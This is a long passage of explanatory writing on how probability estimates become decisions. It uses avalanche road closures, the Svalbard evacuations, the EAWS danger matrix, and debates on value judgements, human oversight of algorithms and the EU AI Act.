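In an invented example, closing the road for a morning costs 40,000 francs in lost work, detours and staff time. Avalanches that reach the open road cost an average of 4 million francs each, including those that hit nobody. The threshold is then 40,000/4,000,000, or 1%.

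This morning the program's estimate is 0.8%. At that probability, leaving the road open costs 32,000 francs on average, which is less than 40,000, so the road should stay open. But the forecaster has a report, which the program lacks, that a large avalanche came down nearby during the night. In past winters, such reports were 2.5 times as common on mornings when an avalanche reached the road as on other mornings with the same estimate, so the report multiplies the odds by 2.5. A probability of 0.8% means odds of 8 to 992, which become 20 to 992, or about 2%. Leaving the road open then costs about 79,000 francs on average, so the road should close.

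Now suppose there was no report and the estimate is still 0.8%. The 4 million francs consist of 1 million for damage, rescue and clearing, and 3 million for deaths, because an avalanche on the open road kills an average of 0.5 people and the service values a life at 6 million. If the canton values a life at 10 million instead, L rises to 6 million and the threshold falls to 0.67%. The road then closes, although the estimated probability of an avalanche has not changed. Any value above 8 million would have the same effect.

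The forecaster's correction concerns a fact, and she may have got it wrong. More winters of records might show that the factor should be 1.2, in which case the road should have stayed open. But avalanche records could not show that a life is worth 10 million francs rather than 6 million. A survey could measure what villagers would pay for a small reduction in risk, but somebody would still have to decide that their answers should set the value. The rest of L is largely factual, including how many people an avalanche on the road kills.

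People can easily mix value judgements into their probability estimates. An official who thinks the threshold is too high may report 2% when she believes 0.8%. This closes the road, but it also distorts her record, so the service will later conclude that she overestimates danger. Anyone who uses her estimate for another purpose will get the wrong number.

Without both costs, a probability isn't enough to make a decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests language models on this. One of its questions gives a machine's temperature, speed and tool wear, and the price of insuring it, but not the cost of an uninsured failure. The correct answer is to report the probability of failure, point out the missing cost and make no decision.

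Thresholds are often chosen less carefully. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that Pauker and Kassirer showed in 1975 how to derive the best threshold for a medical treatment from how good or bad each outcome is for the patient. Researchers have still commonly recommended 50%, which the paper describes as a convention without a clear principle behind it. For the road, 50% would be right only if an avalanche cost 80,000 francs, twice as much as a closure.

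### Can the scientist leave values to others?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the scientists who estimate the probability have to make value judgements, as does whoever sets the threshold. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

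Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of them will get the wrong advice. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everybody with less at stake. The scientist should therefore report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

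The cost-loss rule supports Jeffrey's view. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that if there is a 10% chance of rain, people whose cost-loss ratio is below 10% should take precautions and everyone else should not, so they can all use the same forecast. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) adds that the true probability minimises avoidable expense at every cost ratio. A service that published good probabilities could therefore serve the operators of a school bus and a quarry lorry equally well without knowing the costs and losses either faced.

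Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 0.8% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that textbooks state the laws of physics without attaching probabilities to them. His reply also seems incomplete, because a forecaster has to stop checking at some point and write down a number, and when she stops may depend on how bad a mistake would be.

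Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to choices scientists make long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote.

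If a pathologist counts every doubtful growth as a tumour, dioxin will look more dangerous, which may lead to needlessly strict regulation, while counting none may leave regulation too weak to protect the public. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have fully solved the problem, because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver. Regulators who receive only the final estimate can't apply their own values to these decisions, because they don't know the decisions were made. Douglas also argues that scientists have authority in public decisions, and that excusing them from considering the foreseeable results of their errors would free them from ordinary moral responsibility.

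Avalanche records involve similar choices. An observer looking through cloud may be unsure whether a grey patch is fresh debris. Models trained on her reports will give higher estimates if she records it as an avalanche than if she ignores it.

One answer to Douglas is that scientists can correct for such tendencies. If the service knows that its observers record too many avalanches, it can compare their reports with radar detections and adjust the estimates. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker discusses Eric Winsberg's argument that climate scientists can't do this, because their models contain decades of choices by many people, some of the choices were influenced by social values, and nobody can trace how they all affect a forecast. Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates. Modellers may represent a process in a certain way simply because they already have the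 code for it. Scientists can also report coarse estimates, such as "likely" for a probability of at least about 66%, which different modelling choices would often leave unchanged.

Parker grants that Rudner's older objection still applies to coarse estimates. Any estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and anyone who offers one is judging that this further uncertainty doesn't matter much. Suppose the forecaster can say only that the chance of an avalanche is between 0.4% and 1.4%, and has no reason to favour any value in that range. If the service uses the midpoint, leaving the road open costs 36,000 francs on average, so the road should stay open. At the top of the range the average is 56,000, so a service that wants to avoid the highest possible average cost should close the road. The cost-loss rule doesn't determine which approach to take. Jeffrey thought that preparing for the worst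 was too cautious as a general rule but sometimes right, and that nobody had explained when.

How much this matters depends on how often the service can check its estimates. On ordinary mornings it learns within hours whether an avalanche reached the open road. Over many winters it can correct a constant bias, whether from an observer's caution or a faulty sensor, but it can't do so for an avalanche that comes once in 300 years. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends Jeffrey's ideal within similar limits, arguing that scientists can achieve it where their choice of method adds little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report.

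The form of a report can also force a scientist to make a value judgement. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fails, but she revives his conclusion for science advisers, partly by using a more general assumption about how they have to communicate their results. Avalanche forecasters, for example, publish danger levels rather than probabilities. A forecaster who can't decide between 3+ and 4− has to publish one of them, and she can reasonably ask which mistake would be worse.

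### Values inside the algorithm

A program's developers make some of these choices before anyone has discussed a threshold, such as which outcome to predict. Suppose snow from the north gully reaches the road on 4% of mornings and kills 0.05 people on average when it does, while snow from the south gully reaches it on 1% of mornings but kills one person on average. A program that predicts whether snow will reach the road ranks the north gully as more dangerous, while one that predicts deaths ranks the south gully as five times as dangerous, and both can be perfectly accurate. Similarly, a court that detains people for their risk of missing a hearing will detain different people from a court concerned with violent crime.

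When developers train the program, they also decide how much weight to give a missed event relative to a false alarm. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) points out that a widely used software package weights both errors equally unless the user changes the setting. No calculation can find the best weights, so keeping the default is also a value judgement.

The package also has a "balanced" setting, which weights outcomes only by how rare they are. If avalanches reach the road on 1% of mornings, a missed avalanche counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. In the invented road example, that weight happens to be right, because a miss costs 3.96 million francs more than closing would have, or 99 times the cost of a needless closure. But if avalanches reached the road on 5% of mornings, the weight would fall to 19, although each avalanche would be just as deadly.

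These weights also affect what the program's output means. With a weight of 99, a program will give about 50% on a morning when the true chance is 1%. An official who compared the program's figures with her 1% threshold would count the seriousness of a miss twice, and would close the road whenever the true chance was above about 0.01%. This is a good reason to tell doctors, judges and other decision-makers about such settings, as *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) recommends.

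*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) shows how researchers can state their weights openly. It examines when a donated kidney should leave the usual allocation sequence. Wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence has a weight of 1, wrongly taking it out has a weight of β, and the program keeps it in when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). This is another way to write the cost-loss rule, and β = 99 gives the road's threshold of 1%. The researchers chose seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91% down to 10%. They used 0.5 for their main results, but a reader who disagrees can look at the results for the other values.

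If a program gives only a warning, its users can't adjust how it weighs misses against false alarms. Suppose that in 1,000 mornings a program warns of 8 out of 10 avalanches and gives 50 false alarms. On the road in the example, always closing and never closing would each cost 40 million francs over this period, while following the warnings would cost about 10.3 million. On a quarry road where a closure also costs 40,000 francs but an avalanche costs only 200,000, never closing would cost 2 million and following the warnings about 2.7 million. The quarry's managers would do better to ignore the warnings, but they might have been able to use the probabilities behind them.

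An evaluation can hide the choice of threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) calculates the economic value of icing forecasts for many cost-loss ratios, using the threshold that gives the highest value for each ratio. As the paper explains, this is the most value the forecasts could have, and a service that chose its threshold beforehand might get less.

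Comparing groups raises another question of value. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 50%, and its risk estimates are perfectly calibrated:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 50 | 80 |
| People with a 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People who would not offend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, detained | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

The court treats people with the same risk alike, but people in group A who would not offend are three times as likely to be detained as those in the other group. To make these rates equal, the court would need a different threshold for each group, so it would detain some people and release others with the same risk. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal rates as a measure of fairness. It treats the threshold as reflecting how the decision-maker values correct and mistaken decisions. If each outcome,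 such as a wrongful detention, is equally good or bad in both groups, the best threshold is the same for both. Others may reply that a group already burdened by wrongful detention has a stronger claim to protection. More accurate estimates might narrow the gap between the groups, but they can't show what fairness requires.

The definition of a danger level also contains a value judgement, because it combines the number and size of likely avalanches in a single rating. Somebody has to decide whether many small avalanches are as serious as a few very large ones. A ski tourer may fear the small ones more, because there are more places to trigger them, but only the large ones reach the road, so no single ranking suits both ski tourers and road users. The Swiss danger-level model learned from levels that people had set, so it reproduces the way those people weighed number against size.

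### Does a person have to apply the values each time?

None of this means that a person must make each decision. As defenders of replacement suggest, an accountable body such as a cantonal parliament could set the threshold at 1% in summer and have the barrier close automatically whenever the estimate exceeds it.

The main advantage is consistency. Suppose one official closes the road when the probability of an avalanche exceeds 0.5% and another only when it exceeds 2%. On 100 mornings at 0.6%, the first official closes the road every time, which keeps an average of 0.6 avalanches from reaching an open road. On 100 mornings at 1.8%, the second leaves it open, and an average of 1.8 avalanches reach it. Closing the road on the second set of mornings instead of the first would have required the same number of closures and let an average of 1.2 fewer avalanches reach the open road. If closures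 are equally disruptive and avalanches equally harmful on all these mornings, this is an improvement whatever a life is worth. People who disagree about the right threshold therefore still have a reason to want a single one.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, use "judgement" to mean finding out how good or bad an action would be in a given situation. Uncertain predictions can make this necessary. If a bank knows that a card payment is fraudulent, it can refuse the payment, but if it is unsure, it has to judge how bad it would be to approve a fraud or to turn away an honest customer.

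Some invented payoffs show how their model applies to the road. Closing the road is always worth 6 points. The snow is in one of two equally likely conditions, and in each of them leaving the road open is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 0. An official who knows neither the condition nor the payoffs should close the road and get 6. A perfect forecast of the condition doesn't help her, because she still doesn't know what leaving the road open would be worth. If she can use judgement to work out the payoffs for both conditions without losing any points, her average rises to 7. Adding the forecast then raises it by 1 more point, to 8.

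Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. In their model, judgement takes time, which reduces the payoff. If working out one condition leaves the official with 80% of the payoff, the forecast adds 0.4 points, because she can use it to choose which condition to think about. At 90%, it adds about 1.1. But if she loses nothing by thinking, it adds only 1, because she can easily consider both conditions without the forecast. When judgement is very easy, the two become substitutes, meaning that improving one reduces the value of improving the other.

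This is an argument for judgement, but not necessarily for having a person exercise it every morning. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgement, and in their basic model, what a person learns about the payoffs is lost once she has decided. They say that most of their results still hold when people can build on experience. A road service can go further and record its conclusions as a threshold that a program can apply on every similar morning. Agrawal and colleagues find that the effect of better predictions on the importance of judgement depends greatly on whether the predictions make automated decisions possible.

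A threshold set in summer works only if the consequences are roughly what people expected. Suppose a landslide has blocked the village's other road and a patient needs to reach the hospital. If closing the road now costs 120,000 francs instead of 40,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 3%, and at an estimate of 2% the road should stay open. The parliament could have allowed for this by listing a higher cost for mornings when the other road is blocked, or by letting the program calculate the cost from bus timetables and traffic counts. But nobody can list every possible consequence in advance, so an automatic barrier will sometimes use a threshold that doesn't fit the situation, even if the values behind it are right.

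In such a case, the official mostly contributes facts. She knows about the landslide and the patient, and the canton may already have decided how much a delayed ambulance matters. Her private information is about the consequences of closing rather than about the avalanche. It justifies letting her depart from the threshold when she can name a consequence it leaves out, but not letting her apply her own view of what a life is worth.

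A harder objection is that some losses have no common scale. Closing the road keeps children from school and isolates old people, while leaving it open may kill a bus driver. Many people doubt that francs can measure all of this, and putting numbers on the outcomes doesn't remove the doubt. *Fairness in machine learning* cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for the point that such numbers only express the conclusions of a moral theory and can't replace one. A total can also hide who bears the loss, for example if the same driver takes the risk every morning to save hundreds of commuters an hour.

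This counts against the cost-loss rule more than against deciding in advance. A parliament could reject a single scale and still adopt fixed limits, such as a maximum yearly risk for any one driver and a maximum number of days on which the village may be cut off. The official has no common scale at six in the morning either, and she has less time and fewer people to consult. But fixed limits can conflict. In an exceptional winter, the village may already have been cut off for the maximum number of days when the driver's risk reaches its limit, and somebody then has to decide which limit to break. The parliament could rank the limits beforehand, though its members might not know which they would put first until they faced a real case.

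## Who turns an estimate into action and answers for it?

A parliament can decide in advance how much danger justifies closing a road, but on the day somebody has to work out what the estimate means for a particular place, choose a measure, decide when it starts and ends, and explain it to the people affected. Longyearbyen, a town of about 2,200 people on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, has a good record of who did what because avalanches destroyed homes there twice in 14 months.

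### Evacuating houses in Longyearbyen

On 19 December 2015, after a storm, an avalanche from the mountain Sukkertoppen hit a town in Svalbard, killing two people and destroying 11 residential buildings. The town had no avalanche forecasting service, so the Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE) arranged one within days. In *Avalanche warning in Svalbard* (2020), Engeset, Landrø and colleagues describe how the service worked until early 2019. They helped to run it, so they are partly judging their own work.

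Svalbard's public forecast gives one danger level for a whole region, which is too coarse for deciding which families to move. The local warnings gave the probability that an avalanche would reach particular buildings, usually within 24 hours. Forecasters kept a file on each of 23 avalanche paths above the houses, with its steepness, the weather that typically triggers avalanches there, the buildings below, and simulations of how far the snow would run.

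The warnings went to the Governor, who represents the Norwegian government on Svalbard and decides on evacuations and traffic bans. According to a standing note, a middle or high probability would normally require an evacuation or a traffic ban, avalanches might reach buildings even when the probability was low, and the user of the warning was responsible for managing the uncertainty.

| Step | What instruments and models supplied | What people decided |
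|---|---|---|
| Starting local warnings | Weather forecasts | A regional forecaster judged whether large avalanches might release naturally |
| From region to buildings | Simulated run-outs; in later winters, snow depths from sensors and laser scans | Forecasters judged the probability of an avalanche reaching each group of buildings |
| From probability to measure | Nothing | The Governor decided whether to evacuate or ban traffic, with the standing note as a guide |
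| Timing | New weather forecasts and snow measurements | Forecasters updated the warning at least daily, and the Governor decided how long the measures lasted |
| Explanation | Nothing | The Governor informed residents, together with the local council |

The roles of adviser and decision-maker are less separate than the note implies. Because the note attaches no number to "middle", a forecaster who puts a 2% chance in that category has in effect decided that 2% normally justifies an evacuation. Steele raised this problem about science advisers. A percentage would at least have let the Governor apply her own threshold.

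A decision not to act needs explaining too. In *Oppdatering fra Sysselmannen på Svalbard*, a notice in Norwegian and English, the Governor of Svalbard told residents that two neighbourhoods would not be evacuated "this time", so anyone who disagreed knew whom to ask. The notice cited the weather forecast and the avalanche experts' assessments, which the Governor had discussed with the experts at ten that morning.

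The arrangement failed on 21 February 2017. Up to 20 centimetres of loose snow lay in the town the evening before, and overnight the wind blew fresh snow onto the sheltered slopes. In the morning the regional danger level rose to 4, but nobody warned the residents. An avalanche destroyed two apartment buildings, home to more than 25 people, but nobody died. *Snow avalanches and accountability* (Gunnarsdóttir, Hancock and Eckerstorfer, 2018) explains that the forecasters had no useful measurements of snow depth from the upper slope, where the avalanche started. They had relied on observations from lower down, where there was much less snow, and nobody had ever seen an avalanche start higher up. According to newsinenglish.no's *Another avalanche rams Longyearbyen*, NVE admitted it had made a mistake.

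The hazard map had the same flaw. The avalanche ran beyond the zone that NVE's 2016 map had marked for a 1,000-year avalanche (NVE, 2018). If the map had been right, an avalanche reaching that far would have had about a 0.1% chance of happening in any one year, so the map was probably wrong. NVE concluded that it had to consider more and larger release areas. Somebody has to decide where the snow starts before a simulation can calculate how far it will run, so comparing the forecasters' judgement with a model that used the same assumption would not have revealed the error.

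A later evaluation recommended more attention to uncertainty and a formal quality check, because the warnings depended on a few experts. It also noted that strong wind can raise the danger very quickly even with little loose snow. A program that sounded an alarm whenever those conditions occurred might have done so that morning, but it would also have done so on many mornings when no avalanche came.

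The town has since reduced how often the Governor faces this choice. Longyearbyen Local Council's *Updated avalanche risk assessments and danger zones* (2026) describes new hazard zones below the protective structures now on Sukkertoppen and in the valley Vannledningsdalen. The zones between those two sites hardly changed because the structures don't protect that area, so people living there still depend on someone deciding in time.

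### Choosing a measure and a moment

Even a very good estimate may not settle what to do about the risk. In February 2026, an avalanche buried part of a road near Goppenstein, in the Swiss canton of Valais. Walder (2026), in *Traffic in the Lötschberg region paralyzed*, reports that workers cleared the road the same afternoon, but it stayed closed because more snow could come down. The Federal Roads Office wanted to release that snow with explosives from a helicopter, but the weather was too bad to fly.

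The choice between waiting and blasting depends on how long the danger will last. Suppose a morning's closure costs 40,000 francs and blasting costs 60,000, including the short closure it requires. Waiting is cheaper if the snow will settle by noon, but if the danger will last for three mornings, waiting costs 120,000 francs and blasting is cheaper, provided it works. Even an accurate probability of an avalanche this morning is not enough to make this choice. The road service also needs a forecast for the following days and a pilot who can say when the helicopter can fly.

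A few days later, the danger level in Valais was 5, the highest. *Federal government declares highest avalanche danger level* (Oetiker, 2026) reports that a closure in the Saas Valley cut off every village from Saas-Balen upwards. The municipality of Orsières evacuated about 50 people until at least Wednesday morning, although only a few of the buildings were in the red danger zone. Vibration 108's *Risque d'avalanches : Saint-Gingolph boucle la Route du Frénay* (2026) reports that a commune at the other end of the canton closed one local road to everyone, including walkers, set up a detour, and promised to text residents when the road reopened. The danger level does not specify any of these measures, which depend on which houses people live in during winter, whether there is another road, and how the authority can reach everyone.

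People seem able to turn risk estimates into action well. WSL's *Exceptional avalanche situation in January 2018 well handled* reports that 150 destructive avalanches that month killed no one in settlements or controlled areas, and credits measures that Switzerland introduced after the deadly winter of 1999. However, the analysis came from SLF, which is part of the system it was judging, and a count of deaths can't show how many closures were unnecessary.

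A machine can take the action itself when a person would be too slow. Chunks of ice up to nearly 10,000 cubic metres in size have been breaking off a glacier above a road near the Swiss village of Blatten. One radar already monitors the glacier for large masses of ice speeding up, but it can't reliably detect smaller breaks that could also reach the road. La Télé's *Blatten* (2026) describes the canton's plan to add a second radar before the road reopened in June. It would be connected to traffic lights to warn road users and close the road automatically.

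Such a system needs to detect moving ice early enough for people to get out of the way, not predict it days ahead. At 30 km/h, the speed limit the canton set, a car covers 250 metres in 30 seconds. A pedestrian would need about three minutes, which may be one reason the canton banned pedestrians and cyclists. The officials decided who could use the road and under what conditions, while the radar controlled when the lights turned red. An official watching a screen could hardly improve on the radar's timing, and the task would fit Statler's description of a job that belongs to the machine.

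### A rule for the danger level

A traffic light can follow a simple rule. European avalanche services have tried to write one for something harder, the step from an assessment of the snow to one of the five danger levels. They call it the EAWS matrix, after the association of European Avalanche Warning Services, which adopted the current version in 2022. It is a look-up table with three inputs:

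- *Snowpack stability* is very poor, poor, fair or good. "Very poor" typically means that avalanches release naturally, and "poor" that a person can easily trigger one.
- *Frequency* describes how common places with that stability are: many, some, a few, or none or nearly none.
- *Avalanche size* is the largest size that forecasters can reasonably expect, from 1 to 5.

Avalanche forecasters begin with the lowest stability class. If hardly any places fall into it, they move to the next class, and if stability is good everywhere, the danger level is 1. Otherwise, they look up the level for the combination of stability, how widespread it is, and avalanche size. For example, very poor stability in many places and avalanches of size 3 give level 4. They repeat this for each avalanche problem, such as wind-drifted or wet snow, and normally publish the highest level.

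The developers filled in the table by surveying experts. Each cell shows the level most of them chose, with a second level in brackets if at least 30% chose a different one. The table records how a group of forecasters weighed the number of dangerous places against avalanche size. The previous section described that weighing as a value judgement, and here people made it in advance and published it.

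In *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, Techel, Müller and colleagues (2026) examined how 26 warning services used the table in its first three winters. For each forecast, they entered the recorded stability, frequency and size into the table and compared its main suggestion with the published level. At the median service, the two differed in 4% of cases for dry snow and 7% for wet and gliding snow.

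For dry snow, Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland had by far the highest rates of forecasts that differed from the table, at 36% to 39%. Swiss forecasters record the three inputs but settle the level by discussion, without the table, so their rate shows how often the table would have changed a forecast, rather than how often forecasters overrode it.

Much of the disagreement came from two cells in the table. One is poor stability in some places with avalanches of size 2, where the suggested level is 2 and the alternative is 3. Swiss forecasters recorded this combination 964 times and published level 3 in 57% of those cases. The services in Tyrol, South Tyrol and Trentino recorded it 282 times and published level 3 in 25%. A skier who crosses the border could therefore see a different danger level for snow that forecasters describe in the same words. The other cell, very poor stability in some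 places with avalanches of size 3, lies between levels 3 and 4.

The services disagreed about the inputs for wet snow. Wet-snow avalanches usually release naturally, which by definition suggests very poor stability. Bavarian forecasters chose "very poor" in 92% of cases, while a few services never used it.

The low median rates are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. A forecaster who has chosen poor stability, some places and size 2, but feels the level should be 3, can change the size to 3. The table then gives level 3, and the forecast is recorded as agreeing with it. Techel and colleagues think this may happen but can't tell how often. In the services that followed the table most closely, only 7% of level 3 forecasts came from the ambiguous cell, compared with 26% in those that followed it least. Working backwards from the desired level would produce such a gap, but so would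 a real difference in how the services assess snow.

Two forecasters who both follow the table can still disagree about the danger level. Techel and colleagues calculate that if the two forecasters differ by one class on one input in half of all cases, and agree on everything else, the table will give them different danger levels about 21% of the time. A program that applied the table without error would not remove these disagreements, because they come from the inputs.

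According to the study, nobody can formally validate the table, because no instrument measures the danger level or the three inputs. Researchers could probably still test it in part by checking whether, on the Swiss days in the ambiguous cell, more natural avalanches followed when the forecasters published level 3 than when they published level 2. If so, the forecasters were noticing something that the three inputs had missed. Otherwise, they could have followed the table with no loss. The test would provide little evidence about the value judgement built into the table.

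Techel and colleagues recommend that forecasters document their reasons whenever they depart from the table's main suggestion, which would let others tell a well-founded exception from a habit. They also suggest letting forecasters mark where a case falls within a class, such as "poor" stability that is close to "very poor". In the ambiguous cell, these finer ratings helped explain why forecasters in both groups of services chose level 2 or level 3. Written rules can therefore cover more of this step than the current table does, although they would still depend on someone's assessment of the snow.

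### Why have a responsible person?

When a decision harms someone, people want to know who made it and why. A named official can explain her decision, admit a mistake, and lose her post. Knowing this, she has a reason to ask for another observation before she decides. A program can print its reasons, but it can't be penalized if they are bad. An official can also hear objections from people whose situation no rule foresaw.

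The first Longyearbyen avalanche killed two people, one of them a two-year-old girl, and its aftermath shows how hard it can be to identify who should answer for such deaths. The Governor's office started an inquiry into possible criminal negligence by the Governor, the local council and the company that owned the destroyed buildings. The regional prosecutor dismissed the case, and the girl's parents appealed. A national bureau then investigated and found no criminal liability in November 2017.

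Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues summarise its reasoning. The council had reports about the dangerous slope, but its responsibility for assessing hazards mainly concerned new buildings. The Governor had only limited information about the slope. The company that first owned the houses had built them before it knew of the danger. The national authorities had not prioritised forecasts for Svalbard. Each had part of the knowledge or part of the duty, and an outside firm supplying an algorithm would have been one more party. The parents were left to seek compensation in civil law, where the barriers are generally lower.

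Institutions can also be held accountable. In *Budayeva and others v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible after mudslides struck a town whose authorities had neither warned nor evacuated the residents. The case involved no investigation of criminal negligence by officials. Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues find that Norwegian law seems to hold the authorities responsible rather than the scientists who advise them, whereas some other European countries have held scientists personally liable. A canton could likewise answer for an automatic barrier that it chose, tested and maintained. The need for accountability is therefore a good reason to name in advance who answers for each step, but a weaker reason to have a person make every decision.

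### Overseers who can't oversee, and operators who take the blame

Ben Green, who studies the ethics and politics of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that putting a person in charge of an algorithm can make accountability worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green compares these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concludes that people mostly can't meet them. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and don't judge algorithms reliably even when the law requires it.

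Green therefore thinks the policies do harm. An agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when something goes wrong, even though the agency's managers chose the algorithm. He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it is appropriate to use one for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say in whether to approve the algorithm.

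The evidence on judges and radiologists in earlier sections largely supports Green's diagnosis. But the child-protection workers who resisted faulty scores did roughly what such a policy is meant to achieve, because they could look up the facts behind the score. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the job, so his demand for evidence is more persuasive than a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Real errors in avalanche estimates would take too long to accumulate to provide that evidence, but a road service could insert some wrong estimates into training exercises and count how many the officials catch. The demand for public approval is more debatable, because it would slow down good algorithms as well as bad ones, and the unaided judgements they replace never needed similar approval.

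In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control. She calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here it is the technology's reputation that is protected, at the operator's expense.

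One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They made mistakes, but other people had designed the panel that misled them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The pilots of Statler's 747 had faced a similar handover.

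The road official could end up in the same position. She might receive estimates for 20 gullies at five in the morning, with half an hour to review them and no way to see which sensors have iced up. If an avalanche hits a bus where the program estimated 0.2%, the inquiry will find that the decision was formally hers. Knowing this, she may start closing roads at estimated risks far below the threshold the canton chose, because nobody will blame her personally for a needless closure.

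Elish mainly offers a way to recognise the problem rather than a finished remedy. She wants designers and regulators to examine how a whole system distributes control, and to stop assuming that the nearest human is responsible. For the road, this would mean either giving the official enough time, information and authority to make her own judgement, or making the canton answer for the program's estimates. In Longyearbyen, unlike in Elish's cases, nobody ended up being blamed. Holding only large organisations responsible can avoid scapegoating an individual but still leave the victims without an answer.

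### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

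This answers part of Elish's concern, because an overseer with no real authority would not satisfy the law. It answers less of Green's, because Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to show that overseers improve decisions, and overseers who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it.

The Act classifies systems as high-risk in two main ways. The first covers products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. Software that reads X-rays usually qualifies this way. The second is a list of uses in Annex III, which includes assessing a person's risk of committing a crime, helping judges apply the law to a case, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, setting life and health insurance prices based on risk, and sorting emergency calls. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it only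 does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

Avalanche warning is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. A model that estimates a regional danger level assesses snow, not people, and a forecaster who uses it is probably outside the high-risk rules. A road barrier is a closer case, because Annex III covers AI safety components in managing road traffic. A program that learned from data when to close a road might qualify, but a radar that turns a light red at a fixed signal strength probably would not, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Switzerland and Norway are outside the EU, although the Act can apply to foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

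The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An Austrian road authority that installed a self-learning barrier would therefore have until 2 December 2027 to find out whether it needs an overseer and what that person would have to be able to do.

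## Does the human part shrink as models improve?

Someone who starts overseeing a road barrier in 2027 may find less to correct each winter. Some people conclude that algorithms will support human judgement only until they replace it. An official can improve a program's estimate by giving a second opinion with different errors, knowing facts the program lacks, or handling conditions that are new to it. These people expect better models, more sensors and longer records to make all three contributions less valuable.

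The formula for weighting two estimates supports this for second opinions. In the earlier example, the official's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0, the program's had 0.8, and the correlation was 0.3, so her estimate deserved about a third of the weight. If the program's standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the correlation stays the same, her estimate deserves about a tenth, and including it lowers the standard deviation of the error only from 0.5 to 0.49. If the program's standard deviation falls to 0.3, her estimate deserves no weight, even though her forecasts have not got worse.

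Private information holds its value better as models improve. Suppose the program makes some errors because it calculates badly and others because it lacks data on how much snow the wind moved. Better calculation removes only the first kind, so the missing data accounts for a larger share of the remaining error. The plough driver's call stays useful until the program gets the same information from another source.

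### The proposal for avalanche forecasts

The small gap in measured skill is one reason Techel and colleagues think a move to mainly machine-generated forecasts may be becoming appropriate. Models are also reproducible and can cover more places and times than two or three people can. Forecasters would interpret, check and communicate the models' forecasts instead of producing their own, and they would have more time to talk to the people who use the forecasts.

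The proposal requires models that have live data on avalanches that have already happened and remain reliable in conditions missing from their training data. The service needs a fallback for data or equipment failures, with human expertise as a safeguard. It also has to find a way to present very detailed forecasts, and their uncertainty, to people who might mistake detail for precision.

Techel sounded less sure in February 2025, when he told Hartl that he didn't know whether a purely model-driven approach was the goal. He thought models might do much of the forecasting in ten years, but considered the question very open.

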